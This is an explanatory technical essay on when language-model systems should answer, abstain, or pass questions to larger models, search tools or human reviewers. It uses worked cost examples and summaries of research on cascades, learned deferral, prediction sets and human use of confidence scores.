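Besides answering and abstaining, a system can defer to a larger model or a search tool. Suppose the small model's answer is right with probability p and the larger model's would be right with probability q. A wrong answer costs L more than a right one, and the extra call costs c. Keeping the small model's answer then costs (1 − p)L on average, and passing the question on costs (1 − q)L + c. Passing it on is cheaper when

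(q − p) × L > c

The left side is the gain in the probability of being right, times the cost of an error. Suppose the small model has a 0.5 chance of being right on each of two questions, and the larger model has a 0.9 chance on the first and a 0.5 chance on the second. If an error costs $1 and a call to the larger model costs $0.05, sending it the first question gains 0.4 × $1 − $0.05 = $0.35, and sending it the second loses $0.05. A cut-off on the small model's confidence sends both questions or neither, so the best it can do is send both, for a net gain of $0.30.

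The small model's uncertainty is therefore only a proxy for the gain, q − p. It determines the gain exactly if the larger model is equally likely to be right on every question, because the gain then depends only on p. If the larger model is always right, the system should pass a question on when 1 − p exceeds c/L, which is Chow's rule with a rejection cost γ of c/L. But questions that a small model gets wrong are often hard for a larger one too, so q tends to fall along with p.

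### How a cascade works

A cascade orders its models from cheapest to most expensive and sets a confidence cut-off for every model except the last. The cheapest model answers first. If its confidence is above its cut-off, the user sees that answer, and if not, the next model answers the same question. If the question reaches the last model, the user sees its answer regardless of confidence. The operator pays for every model that ran, including those whose answers the user never saw.

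Suppose method A, recalibrated, scores the small model's 100 answers in the running example, and a larger model answers the same questions.

| Confidence in the small model's answer | Questions | Small model right | Larger model right | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 50 | 48 | 49 | 0.02 |
| 0.57 | 30 | 17 | 25 | 0.27 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 5 | 8 | 0.15 |

With the same costs as before, the 0.57 and 0.25 groups are worth passing on and the 0.96 group is not. The cascade makes 2 + 5 + 12 = 19 errors and spends $2.50 on calls, for a total of $21.50. The larger model alone makes 18 errors and costs $5 to run, for a total of $23, and the small model alone makes 30 errors. (These totals leave out the small model's own price.)

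The larger model is right on 82% of all the questions but on only 66% of the ones it receives from the small model. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling*, call this adverse selection. An operator who ignored it would expect the larger model to make 9 errors on the 50 questions it receives, but it makes 17.

Zellinger and Thomson set the cut-offs by minimizing the error rate plus a weight times the average cost, which is equivalent to applying the deferral rule with L equal to one over the weight. They first recalibrate each model's confidence, then fit a statistical model of how the confidences of neighbouring models vary together to predict the effect of any set of cut-offs. For cascades of three or more models, this improved the area under the curve of error against cost by an average of 4.3% compared with a standard search method,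 and by 10.2% when they had 30 or fewer labelled examples. But cut-offs can't separate answers that share the same score. On MMLU, GPT-4o mini gave its answer a raw probability of exactly 1 on 45.7% of the questions, so a cascade must either keep all of those answers or pass all of those questions on.

### Abstaining before the larger model runs

A cascade can also abstain, and then it matters which model decides. If only the last model can abstain, the operator pays for an expensive call on questions that end without an answer. In Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025), in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, the small model gets two cut-offs. It answers above the higher one, passes the question on between the two, and abstains below the lower one. They judge the result by its cascade loss:

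error rate + a × average cost + b × abstention rate

The error rate counts only wrong answers that the user sees. The weights a and b measure how bad a dollar spent and an abstention are compared with an error, so b is Chow's rejection cost γ. The operator chooses the cut-offs that minimize this loss.

In the example, suppose an abstention costs $0.25, which corresponds to a penalty λ of 3. The small model should still answer the 0.96 group. A question in the 0.57 group costs $0.25 if the system abstains and about $0.22, including the call, if the larger model answers it, so the system should pass it on. A question in the 0.25 group would cost $0.65 if the larger model answered it, so the small model should abstain without calling the larger model. The total is $13.50 per 100 questions. If only the larger model could abstain, the system would also pay for 20 calls that end in abstention,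 raising the total to $14.50.

This assumes that confidence scores can't separate right from wrong among the larger model's 20 answers in the last group. If they could identify the 8 right ones, passing the group on would cost $4 ($1 in calls and $3 in abstentions), less than the $5 for abstaining on all 20. Early abstention therefore works best when the larger model's confidence would add little to the small model's.

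Zellinger and colleagues compared the two designs on six benchmarks, using pairs of models from Meta, OpenAI and Alibaba and about 300 labelled examples to set the cut-offs. Early abstention lowered the cascade loss by 2.2% on average, though the change on individual benchmarks ranged from a 7.3% reduction to a 2% increase. Systems with early abstention abstained 4.1% more often, cost 13.0% less and made 5.0% fewer errors. Results also varied widely between model pairs. On school mathematics problems, the loss fell by 12% when the smallest Llama model passed questions to the largest, but rose by 12% when one Qwen model passed them to another.

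The gains were concentrated where cost had a large weight and abstaining had a small penalty, as expected from the example. The 2.2% is an average over an even grid of the weights a and b, so an operator with a particular pair of weights could gain much more or nothing. The result still matters for design because a company that buys access to a finished cascade can add abstention at the end but not in the middle.

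### Putting a price on errors

Both weights in the cascade loss are relative to an error, so an operator still has to work out what an error is worth. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, July 2025) proposes expressing everything in dollars. The cost of handling a question is the price of the computation, plus the price of latency times the seconds the user waits, plus the price of an error if the answer is wrong, plus the price of abstention if the system doesn't answer. Each price is the amount at which the organization running the system would be indifferent between paying and accepting the bad outcome.

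They illustrate this with medical diagnosis. A malpractice payout averages about $500,000, and two thirds of suits involve a genuine error. They estimate one suit per 100,000 diagnoses and one error per 100 diagnoses, so the chance that an error leads to a suit is (2/3 × 1/100,000) / (1/100), or about 1 in 1,500. The price of an error is therefore about $333, which the same passage rounds to $1,000. This calculation counts only what the error costs the doctor or insurer and leaves out harm to patients who never sue, so anyone setting a threshold for the patient's benefit should use a much higher figure.

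Zellinger and Thomson then asked when a cascade beats the larger model alone. They set the cut-off on 250 of the hardest questions in the MATH benchmark and tested it on another 250. The larger model was Qwen3 235B-A22B, a reasoning model, and the small model was Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B or GPT-4.1. They measured the small model's confidence by asking it whether its answer was right. When delay cost nothing, the larger model alone was generally the better choice once an error cost more than $0.10. Because the larger model is slow, this threshold rose to $10 per error when waiting cost $0.50 per minute, and to $1,000 when waiting cost $10 per minute.

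The paper concludes that anyone automating meaningful human work should usually use the most powerful model available, because an error costs so much more than a model call. It reaches a similar conclusion when comparing reasoning models with cheaper ones, ignoring delay. The paper gives two figures for how much an error must cost before reasoning models are the better choice, $0.01 in its summary and $0.20 in its results, but both are small compared with a few minutes of a person's wages.

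The running example has such a crossover too. The cascade saves $0.05 on each of the 50 questions the small model keeps, but the chance of a right answer is 0.02 lower. The larger model alone is therefore better when 0.02 × L exceeds $0.05, that is, when an error costs more than $2.50. There would be no crossover if the small model were as accurate as the larger one on the questions it keeps, because the cascade would then be cheaper whatever an error costs.

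In one exception, the cascade starting with Llama 3.1 405B beat the larger model alone at error prices up to $10,000, although Llama 3.1 405B did worse by itself than Llama 3.3 70B. Zellinger and Thomson attribute this to its better judgment of its own answers. That is probably right, but Llama 3.1 405B also graded every answer in the experiment, which may have favoured its self-assessment. They think this effect is small because the grader saw the reference answer. The comparison also depends on only a few answers, because with 250 test questions and an error price of $10,000, each extra error adds $40 to the average cost per question.

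### Errors that the models share

Zellinger and Thomson explain the results with a formula for a cascade's error rate. It takes the error rate of a system that passes on the same share of questions at random, subtracts the covariance between passing a question on and the small model being wrong on it, and adds the covariance between passing it on and the larger model being wrong. In the example, passing on half the questions at random would give a 24% error rate. The first covariance is 0.13 and the second is 0.08, so the cascade's error rate is 0.24 − 0.13 + 0.08 = 0.19, or 19%.

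They treat the second covariance as much smaller than the first in practice and rate the small model by the first alone. The example shows what this can hide, since shared errors cancel more than half of what the score achieves. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, studied the problem in more detail and put it in terms of AUROC. Averaged over all shares of questions passed on, a two-model cascade is more accurate than random passing by

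p̄(1 − p̄)(AUROC for the small model − ½) − q̄(1 − q̄)(AUROC for the larger model − ½)

where p̄ and q̄ are the models' overall accuracies. Both AUROCs use the small model's score, the first to rank the small model's own answers and the second to rank the larger model's.

Method A has an AUROC of 0.855 for the small model and 0.859 for the larger one. The first term is 0.075 and the second is 0.053, so the cascade gains 2.2 percentage points over random passing. If the larger model's 18 errors were spread evenly over the three groups, the second term would be zero and the gain would be 7.5 points, but the small model's AUROC would still be 0.855. Besides assuming costs that nobody chose, AUROC leaves out how the larger model's errors are spread over the groups, which matters when the alternative to answering is another model that can also fail.

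Bouchard tested this with simulated scores that all had an AUROC of 0.90 on the first model's answers. Some reflected only whether that model was right. Others also reflected how many of the other models got the question wrong, as a score would if it measured general difficulty. The table compares scores that had no difficulty signal to those that had the most.

| Benchmark | AUROC for the later answer: own errors only | AUROC for the later answer: most shared difficulty | Gain over random, points: own errors only | Gain over random, points: most shared difficulty |
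|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.68 | 0.89 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| TriviaQA | 0.71 | 0.91 | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| MATH | 0.67 | 0.93 | 3.9 | −1.1 |
| SimpleQA | 0.59 | 0.79 | 3.2 | −1.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.64 | 0.89 | 5.3 | −0.1 |

On three benchmarks, the scores that most reflected difficulty shared by both models did worse than passing questions on at random, because they sent the larger model many questions that it also got wrong. These scores had the same excellent AUROC as the others.

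### What cascades gain with real scores

For the main experiment, Bouchard used eight models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and MiniMax-M2.7, and the five benchmarks in the table. Of the nine scores used as triggers, five came directly from token probabilities and four came from small models trained on labelled answers. The 500 budgets ranged from the average cost of the cheapest model to that of the most accurate one. For each budget, Bouchard used half the questions to find the best models and cut-offs and the other half to test the choice, and repeated this over 50 random splits.

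Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model within the same budget, depending on the benchmark and the score. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model didn't help in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest improvement was 0.43 points. The lack of improvement was partly due to overfitting, since longer cascades always did at least as well as two-model ones on the questions used to choose them. But even when Bouchard chose and tested cascades on the same questions, a third model never added more than 0.9 points at any budget. With simulated scores that had an AUROC of 0.9 and reflected only each model's own errors, a third model added 0.4 to 1.1 points on four benchmarks, but difficulty shared across models removed these gains.

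Bouchard finds that cascades gain up to 8 points, while Zellinger and Thomson advise using the most powerful model, but they study different questions. Bouchard averages over fixed budgets, most of them too small to pay for the most accurate model on every question, whereas Zellinger and Thomson consider how much an operator should be willing to spend. A company that loses $5 on each error would not choose most of those budgets, but a company that labels a billion product descriptions might, because each error costs it only a fraction of a cent.

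Bouchard also proves that at the best cut-offs, the ratio of expected gain in accuracy to expected further cost is the same at every stage of the cascade. If it were higher at one stage, the operator could get more right answers for the same money by passing on more questions there and fewer elsewhere. This is the deferral rule again, with the budget determining the cost assigned to an error. A search guided by this condition came within 0.12 points of the accuracy of an exhaustive search.

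The score that triggers the handoff can be very weak. In Bouchard's selected two-model cascades, the first model's scores had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.80. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested stated confidence as a way to decide which questions to pass to people. Across eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, it found AUROCs from about 0.47 to 0.66. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model and task, however often the model was wrong. An operator building a cascade on a small model like these should look for a score other than stated confidence before adding a larger model.

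### Predicting the gain itself

Since the deferral rule depends on q − p, a developer can train a predictor for that difference instead of for p. Bouchard trained two scores to predict whether the current model was right and two others, with the same inputs, to predict the difference in correctness between the next model and the current one. With embeddings (numerical summaries) of the question and answer as inputs, predicting the difference raised a two-model cascade's gain by 1.3 to 2.7 points on four of five benchmarks and left it unchanged on MMLU. With token probabilities as inputs, the improvements were at most 0.6 points. The trained scores didn't always beat the untrained ones. On MMLU, the average-entropy score gained 3.9 points, compared with 2.3 for the embedding-based prediction of the difference.

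Warren and Dras (2025), in *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, aimed at the same target in a cascade from Llama 2 13B to Llama 2 70B. Their method has three parts:

1. It records how strongly each layer of the small model favours each possible answer, not only the last layer.
2. A language model with 86 million parameters reads the question and predicts how confident the large model would be. It costs almost nothing to run, and the large model doesn't run at all at this point.
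3. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, combines these signals into the probability that the small model is wrong and the large one right.

The tests used four sets of multiple-choice questions, one of them split into an easy and a hard part. The baseline sent the larger model the questions where the small model's top answer had the lowest probability. When the baseline sent 20% of the questions, the new method reached the same accuracy by sending between 9% and 18%, which lowered the total cost of running both models by 6% to 29%. When the baseline sent 40%, the cost fell by 10% to 42.5%.

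The largest saving came on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. There, the version that used only the small model's internal layers did slightly better overall than the full method, so this saving isn't evidence that predicting the gain helps. On MMLU, about three quarters of the improvement over the baseline came from predicting the large model's confidence. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the test covers only multiple-choice questions, so the percentages may not carry over to current models or open-ended answers.

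Another way to get closer to the gain is to separate what the small model doesn't know from what nobody could predict. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models*, Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan (2026) start from the fact that a calibrated model can still be overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others. If a model gives a confidence of 0.5 to a hundred answers and fifty are right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its true chance of being right may be 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.1 on the rest. Melo and colleagues call the loss from such hidden differences grouping loss. They estimate it for local groups of similar questions, along with the excess decision risk, which is how much worse a decision based on the model's prediction is than the best possible one.

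They then build cascades that pass on the predictions with high excess decision risk, and report higher accuracy at lower cost than competing methods. This makes sense because a stronger model can supply missing knowledge but can't predict the result of a fair coin toss. Excess decision risk is still only a proxy for how much passing a question on will help, since the larger model may lack the same knowledge.

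### Searching when the model is unsure

A system can also pass a question to a search tool. The same model then reads the documents the tool finds and answers again. The rule is the same, with q as the model's chance of being right after reading the documents. This q can be lower than p, because an irrelevant document can lead the model to change a correct answer.

*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, January 2025) compared 35 ways of deciding when to search. Eight were recent systems designed for this purpose, and 27 were standard uncertainty scores, each with a small classifier trained to turn the score into a decision. The tests used Llama 3.1 8B, documents from Wikipedia, and 500 questions from each of six datasets. The last three datasets in the table require combining facts from several documents.

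| Questions | Right, never searching | Right, always searching | Right, best uncertainty score | Share searched with that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 81% |
| SQuAD | 17.6% | 31.2% | 31.8% | 96% |
| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% | 66.2% | 28% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8% | 37.4% | 38.4% | 98% |
| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 41.0% | 41.4% | 99% |
| MuSiQue | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.4% | 99% |

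Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores consistently beat always searching in both quality and efficiency, but only the TriviaQA result clearly supports this. On TriviaQA, the best score avoided 72% of the searches and gave 26 more right answers out of 500. On the other datasets the improvement was 2 to 8 answers, and the best score was picked from 27 using the same test questions, so some of the improvement is luck.

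Using the scores also adds model calls, because the model has to answer once before a score exists and again if the system searches. On four of the datasets, the model ran about twice per question, compared with once if the system always searched. An operator who pays for the model but searches for free would have done better by always searching on these four. The reported number of model calls is one plus the share of questions searched, which leaves out the extra samples that two of the leading scores, Lexical Similarity and EigValLaplacian, need to measure agreement between answers.

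The purpose-built systems ran the model more often, between 1.5 and 80 times per question, and their accuracy sometimes justified the extra calls. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, DRAGIN, which rewrites its search query as it goes along, got 45.6% of questions right with 5.8 model calls per question, while the best uncertainty score got 38.4% right with 2.0. If searches are free, the 7.2-point gain justifies the 3.8 extra calls when avoiding an error is worth more than about 53 calls.

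Uncertainty scores that were better at detecting gaps in the model's knowledge often, but not reliably, led to more right answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured detection by the AUROC for whether the model would be right without searching, and the scores' rankings by AUROC and by right answers had a correlation of 0.65. Scores based on agreement between samples gave the most right answers, while scores based on token probabilities had the highest AUROC. The two rankings differed more for the purpose-built systems. On Natural Questions, SeaKR, which uses the model's internal states, had the highest AUROC (0.64) but the lowest share of right answers (40.6%), below a model that never searches. On TriviaQA, DRAGIN had the most right answers, although its AUROC of 0.52 was barely better than chance.

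The deferral rule explains how this can happen. A detector of knowledge gaps estimates p, but the benefit of a search also depends on q. On MuSiQue, the model was wrong 89% of the time without searching, so even a perfect detector would trigger a search on 89% of the questions. But searching didn't raise the share of right answers, so a system that decided by the gain from searching would hardly search at all. The quality of the search tool also affects every method's results, so a good trigger may look bad if the tool finds the wrong documents.

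### When model prices change

The price of a call enters the deferral rule only through the ratio c/L, so changing the price moves the cut-off even if the models and questions stay the same. The next table gives the total cost of 100 questions in the running example at four prices for the larger model. An error still costs $1, and the total leaves out the small model's price.

| Price of a call | Small model alone | Larger model alone | Cascade, cut-off on confidence | Cascade, choosing by gain |
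|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | $30 | $19 | $19 | $19 |
| $0.05 | $30 | $23 | $21.50 | $21.50 |
| $0.20 | $30 | $38 | $29 | $28 |
| $0.30 | $30 | $48 | $30 | $30 |

If a call costs $0.01, every question is worth passing on, and at $0.30 none is, so a cascade improves on the better single model only between these prices. At $0.20 the call is worth making for the 0.57 group, where the gain is 0.27, but not for the 0.25 group, where it is 0.15. A confidence cut-off that passes on the 0.57 group also passes on the 0.25 group, which costs an extra dollar. Knowing the gain therefore matters most when calls are expensive compared with errors.

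If every model becomes ten times cheaper and the cost of an error stays the same, the cascade still saves the same percentage of the computing bill, but the bill matters less relative to errors. If we ignore delay, dividing all the prices by ten has the same effect on the choice of system as multiplying the cost of an error by ten. The crossover in the running example would fall from $2.50 to $0.25 per error, and the $0.10 that Zellinger and Thomson found would fall to $0.01. Cheaper models strengthen their advice to use the larger model alone, as long as the accuracies don't change. A new, more expensive model at the top of the cascade would raise the crossover again, unless it was also much more accurate on the questions the small model keeps.

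The small model's price also matters, because the cascade calls that model on every question. At $0.05 per call to the larger model, the cascade in the example saves $1.50 per 100 questions over the larger model alone, before counting the small model's cost. It therefore stops saving money if a call to the small model costs more than 1.5 cents. Warren and Dras's figures are consistent with a small model that costs 13/70 as much as the large one, the ratio of their sizes. If the small model cost half as much as the large one and the same questions were passed on, the 42.5% saving on BoolQ would fall to about 28%.

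Of these experiments, only Bouchard's varied prices directly. It fixed the prices of the cheapest and most expensive models and moved the prices of the six others between them in nine patterns. With the real scores, a third model still added nothing on four of the five benchmarks under any pattern, and it helped slightly on TriviaQA under all nine. With the simulated scores of AUROC 0.9, the pattern changed the third model's contribution by 0.7 to 1.4 points on those same benchmarks other than LiveCodeBench. This is good evidence that two models are usually enough, but it provides little evidence about how much the second model adds when the price gap between the cheapest and most expensive models narrows or widens.

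An operator with estimates of both p and q can recompute the decision for each question as soon as a price changes, while an operator with only a cut-off tuned for the old prices has to tune it again. Replacing the larger model changes q, so both operators then need labelled answers from the new model, including answers to questions that used to stay with the small model.

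## Passing hard questions to a person

A person can also be the fallback. The deferral rule still applies, but q is now the person's chance of being right and c is the cost of the review. Human review costs far more than a model call, and people also make mistakes, possibly on the same questions as the model. They may also ignore the model's confidence if they see it.

Suppose an error costs $20 and a reviewer who earns $30 an hour spends four minutes on each question, so each review costs $2. Passing a question to the reviewer then saves money only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 0.10. The table shows the groups of recalibrated method A and two reviewers, X and Y, who would each get 80 of the 100 questions right if they answered them all.

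| Confidence in the model's answer | Questions | Model right | Reviewer X right | Reviewer Y right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 50 | 48 | 40 | 49 |
| 0.57 | 30 | 17 | 24 | 23 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 5 | 16 | 8 |

The model alone costs $600 in errors, and either reviewer alone costs $600 in errors and wages. If the model answers the top group and a reviewer answers the other 50 questions, the total falls to $340 with X and $520 with Y. The savings differ because X makes mistakes evenly across the groups, while Y makes more mistakes where the model does. An operator who knew only that both reviewers are 80% accurate could not tell which saving to expect.

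Most real reviewers probably fall between X and Y. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) found that language models' uncertainty has a weak to moderate positive correlation with people's, depending on the task and the model. This evidence is indirect because people can be unsure about questions they get right.

An operator can set a rule that sends low-confidence questions to a reviewer, whose answer is final, or have the system show a person each answer with its confidence and let them decide.

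### Training a model to defer

In learned deferral, a classifier learns during training when to choose an extra option, "defer", instead of one of its ordinary labels. In 2018, Madras and co-authors proposed training on the combined errors of the model and the person. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag found a training loss for this whose minimum gives the best policy.

The model divides a total of 1 among the labels and "defer", and picks the option with the largest share. On each training example, the loss is minus the logarithm of the share given to the true label. If the expert got that example right, the loss also includes minus the logarithm of the share given to "defer". If the most likely label has probability p and the expert is right with probability q, the average loss is lowest when that label's share is p/(1 + q) and the share of "defer" is q/(1 + q). The model therefore defers when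 q is greater than p, which is the deferral rule for an expert whose time costs nothing.

An ordinary uncertainty score estimates only p, but this method also learns q from the expert's past answers. With reviewer X, it would learn to have the model answer the 0.96 group, where X does worse than the model. However, it needs the expert's answers on the training examples, and it may need retraining for a new expert.

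*Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compares two learned methods with five uncertainty scores on 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye. About 3% showed glaucoma, a disease that gradually destroys nerve fibres. The scores came from the network's probability, ensembles (several networks trained separately), dropout, a Bayesian network and SWAG, which samples new networks around an average of the weights reached during training. The paper measures balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on diseased and healthy eyes, for the images that the system kept rather than deferring to a person. If a method defers the right images, this figure should rise as it defers more.

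On ordinary test images, the figure rose for the network's own probability, the Bayesian network and SWAG, and fell for dropout. The two learned methods did well at first, but the accuracy of one began to fall once it had deferred about 15% of the images, and the other once it had deferred about 40%. Each deferral cost also required training a new model, and a small change in the cost could change the deferral rate greatly. The uncertainty scores needed only a new cut-off, though some were so sensitive that a small change in the cut-off made the system defer every image.

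The researchers then added blur or noise to the images. Blur did little harm, but with noise only SWAG and the Bayesian network still behaved as expected, and the two-stage learned method consistently deferred images that it had classified correctly. They also tried photographs from a camera that the training data did not include. No model classified these well enough for a meaningful test of deferral, so the evidence on unfamiliar images comes only from those with added blur or noise.

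Wundram and Baumgartner conclude that uncertainty scores are a promising alternative to learned deferral. That is fair for the methods they tested, but those methods lacked the main advantage of learned deferral because their losses give deferring a fixed weight instead of using the expert's record. In the two-stage method, where this weight is β, the algebra above implies that the model defers when its top probability is below β, which is again Chow's rule. The experiment therefore tested whether training can find a confidence threshold, and it involved no human reviewer.

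The measure may also be unfair to the two-stage method, which mostly deferred images that did show glaucoma. The researchers call this a shortcut because the method deferred these images regardless of how well it classified them, but a screening service might want a doctor to see those patients anyway. Deferring them lowers balanced accuracy because the diseased eyes left with the system are the ones it missed.

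### A cascade that ends with an expert

Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, use a cascade in which a Llama model with 1 billion parameters answers first, one with 8 billion parameters takes the questions it passes on, and a human expert takes the rest. To estimate confidence, they ask a model whether the answer is right, take the probability of "yes", and recalibrate it with 100 labelled answers. They minimize the same kind of cascade loss as Zellinger and colleagues, except that abstaining means asking the expert.

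The weight on asking the expert is set at 0.1, so one review counts as a tenth of an error. Assuming the expert is always right, this gives a confidence threshold of 0.9. If the expert were right only 90% of the time, the expected loss from asking would be 0.1 for the review plus 0.1 for the expert's errors, and the threshold would fall to 0.8.

They also set the cost of the expert's review very low. They calculate a model's computing cost by multiplying its size in billions of parameters by the number of tokens, counting each token written as five, and then by 0.00001. By this formula, when the larger model reads a 150-token question and writes 220 tokens, the call costs 0.1, the same as the expert's review. In a hospital, a doctor's review would cost far more than a short reply from a small model, so the balance between the larger model and the expert would differ in practice.

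Before adding the expert, Fanconi and van der Schaar tested how much accuracy the two models together gained per unit of computing, compared with replacing the small model with the large one. When the large model checked the small one's answers, the gain per unit was 118% higher on easy school science questions and 38% higher on harder ones. On two sets of medical exam questions the differences were 6% and −4%, with standard errors above 9 points, so there is no sign of a benefit. When the small model checked its own answers, there was no sign of a benefit on any of the four sets.

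They then ran the full system on 1,000 questions from each set and adjusted the cut-offs as the expert's answers came in. On three sets, including one of the medical ones, the total loss was lower than for either model paired with the expert. On the fourth, MedQA, the result was unclear. They call the total loss "cumulative regret", but it isn't measured against a best policy.

Two details of the design could make the system send the wrong questions to the expert. First, it asks the expert when the standard deviation of the recalibrated probability is high. The standard deviation measures uncertainty about the probability, not how likely the answer is to be wrong. If the large model's answer has an estimated 0.3 chance of being right and the standard deviation is low, the system shows the answer, although a threshold of 0.9 on the probability would send it for review. Second, the formula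 for adjusting the cut-offs counts every question sent to the expert as an error, on top of the 0.1. If the experiments used the formula as printed, asking the expert would hardly ever have been worthwhile.

### What a score is worth to a rational reader

When the person decides, a score helps only if it changes the decision for the better. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, give a way to calculate the most that it could help. They imagine a perfectly rational reader who knows how often each signal goes with each outcome and always takes the action with the lowest expected loss. The value of the signal is

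Δ = R∅ − R

where R is this reader's expected loss with the signal, and R∅ is the expected loss when the reader knows only the overall frequencies and must choose one action for every case.

For the choice between accepting and rejecting an answer, this is the value of a score as defined earlier. At λ = 3, it is 42 points for method A and 30 for method B. Method A does not need recalibrating for this reader, who already knows that a score of 0.95 from it means a 57% chance that the answer is correct.

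Real readers earn less than a rational reader would. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) divides the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from accepting too many or too few answers, and discrimination loss, which comes from accepting the wrong ones. To separate the two, it calculates what a rational reader would earn if forced to accept the same number of answers as the real reader.

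Suppose a real reader with λ = 3 sees method A's scores and accepts 60 answers: 40 from the top group, 15 from the middle and 5 from the bottom. On average these earn 12.6 points. A rational reader who had to accept 60 would take the whole top group and 10 answers from the middle, and earn 34.7. The reliance loss is (42 − 34.7)/42, or 17% of the score's value, and the discrimination loss is (34.7 − 12.6)/42, or 53%. This reader mainly needs to follow the score more closely, and would recover little by just accepting fewer answers.

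A person who knows something the model doesn't can make better decisions than someone using the score alone. Suppose a pharmacist reviews method A's 30 middle answers, 17 of which are right, and judges 18 of them correct. Of those, 15 are right. At λ = 3, someone using only the score would reject all 30, but accepting the pharmacist's 18 earns 15 − 9 = 6 points. The score of 0.57 is accurate for the 30 answers as a group, but too low for the 18 the pharmacist judges correct and too high for the other 12.

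Hullman and colleagues therefore limit their claim for calibrated probabilities. If the reader knows nothing that the model doesn't, no other signal about the outcome is more useful than an accurate probability. If the reader knows something the model doesn't, the best signal is a probability that accounts for both the model's information and the reader's. The second case includes a doctor who talks to the patient and anyone who can look the answer up.

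### Prediction sets

A prediction set is a list of possible answers that should contain the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 95%. The usual method, split conformal prediction, builds it in four steps:

1. Collect labelled cases that the model did not see in training.
2. For each case, subtract the probability that the model gave to the right answer from 1.
3. Sort the results and take a cut-off near the 95th percentile. With 99 cases, this is the 95th smallest value.
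4. For a new case, list every answer whose probability, subtracted from 1, is at or below the cut-off.

If the new cases resemble the labelled ones, the lists will contain the right answer at least 95% of the time on average, but this doesn't guarantee 95% for any single list. For example, a system could reach 95% by including the right answer almost always for common skin conditions and much less often for rare ones.

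A prediction set lists possible answers without their probabilities. Suppose a model gives psoriasis a probability of 0.90 and melanoma 0.08 for one photograph, and 0.50 and 0.48 for another, and both produce the set "psoriasis, melanoma". A doctor should treat these patients differently but would see the same set for both. Hullman and colleagues show that, because of this missing information, no single way of using a set is best for a reader who wants the best average outcome. In studies they cite, some people formed their own judgment and checked whether it was in the set, while others considered only the options in the set. Depending on the setting, such strategies can do better or worse than acting on the overall frequency of each possible answer without seeing any set.

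Sets do suit some readers. Kiyani and co-authors, whose proof Hullman and colleagues summarize, showed that a set is the right input for someone who wants to limit the worst outcome. That person should choose the action whose worst result over the listed answers is least bad. A short list also saves the reader's attention when there are a thousand possible labels. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, the person proposes the set and the AI system edits it. The best system uses one cut-off to remove the person's options and another to add options the person missed, with a limit on how often it may remove the correct answer.

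### What people did with confidence scores

The experiment closest to ordinary use tested a language model's own uncertainty scores. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people eight hard medical questions each and showed them answers that GPT-4o-mini had already written. Four of the answers were wrong. People could follow the links in an answer or search the web before deciding. A quarter of them saw no score, and the others saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or shading on uncertain words.

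| Display | People's accuracy | Agreed with the model |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 65.7% | 67.4% |
| One score per answer | 61.7% | 65.7% |
| A score for each step | 64.6% | 66.9% |
| Shaded words | 64.8% | 73.0% |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, and no display did better than showing nothing. But shaded words made people agree with the model more often, which doesn't help when half of its answers are wrong. People who saw a score for each step searched the web less often and were less confident in their final answers.

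These figures can't show whether people used the scores badly or the scores themselves were poor. Villavicencio and colleagues wanted to show what current methods produce, so they did not choose questions for the quality of the scores, and they note that such scores are often overconfident. They also varied the correctness of the answers and the size of the uncertainty across the questions. If high scores went with wrong answers about as often as with right ones, even a perfectly rational reader would have gained nothing from them. The test was also too small to reliably detect a modest benefit, because with 384 answers per display, the 95% margin on a difference in accuracy is about 7 percentage points.

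An earlier, preliminary study suggests that people can tell a useful score from a useless one. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), 181 people took a multiple-choice exam with answers from a small language model, Mistral 7B. They relied on the model more when an informative score was high, and generally ignored randomly generated scores.

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn to correct a misleading score. They told 200 participants that an AI had judged which colour had the most dots in a brief animation, and showed them its answer and confidence. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so participants could use only the confidence to judge whether the AI was right. Participants learned the correct result after each of 50 rounds. The simulated AI was right half the time, and its scores were roughly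 accurate, too high, too low, or reversed, so that high confidence meant a wrong answer. The last column below shows the share of the possible improvement that participants achieved, given that guessing is right 50% of the time and an ideal reader is right 97% of the time.

| Scores | Accuracy, rounds 1–10 | Accuracy, rounds 41–50 | Share of possible improvement, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% | 77% |
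| Too high | 55% | 87% | 79% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% | 81% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% | 40% |

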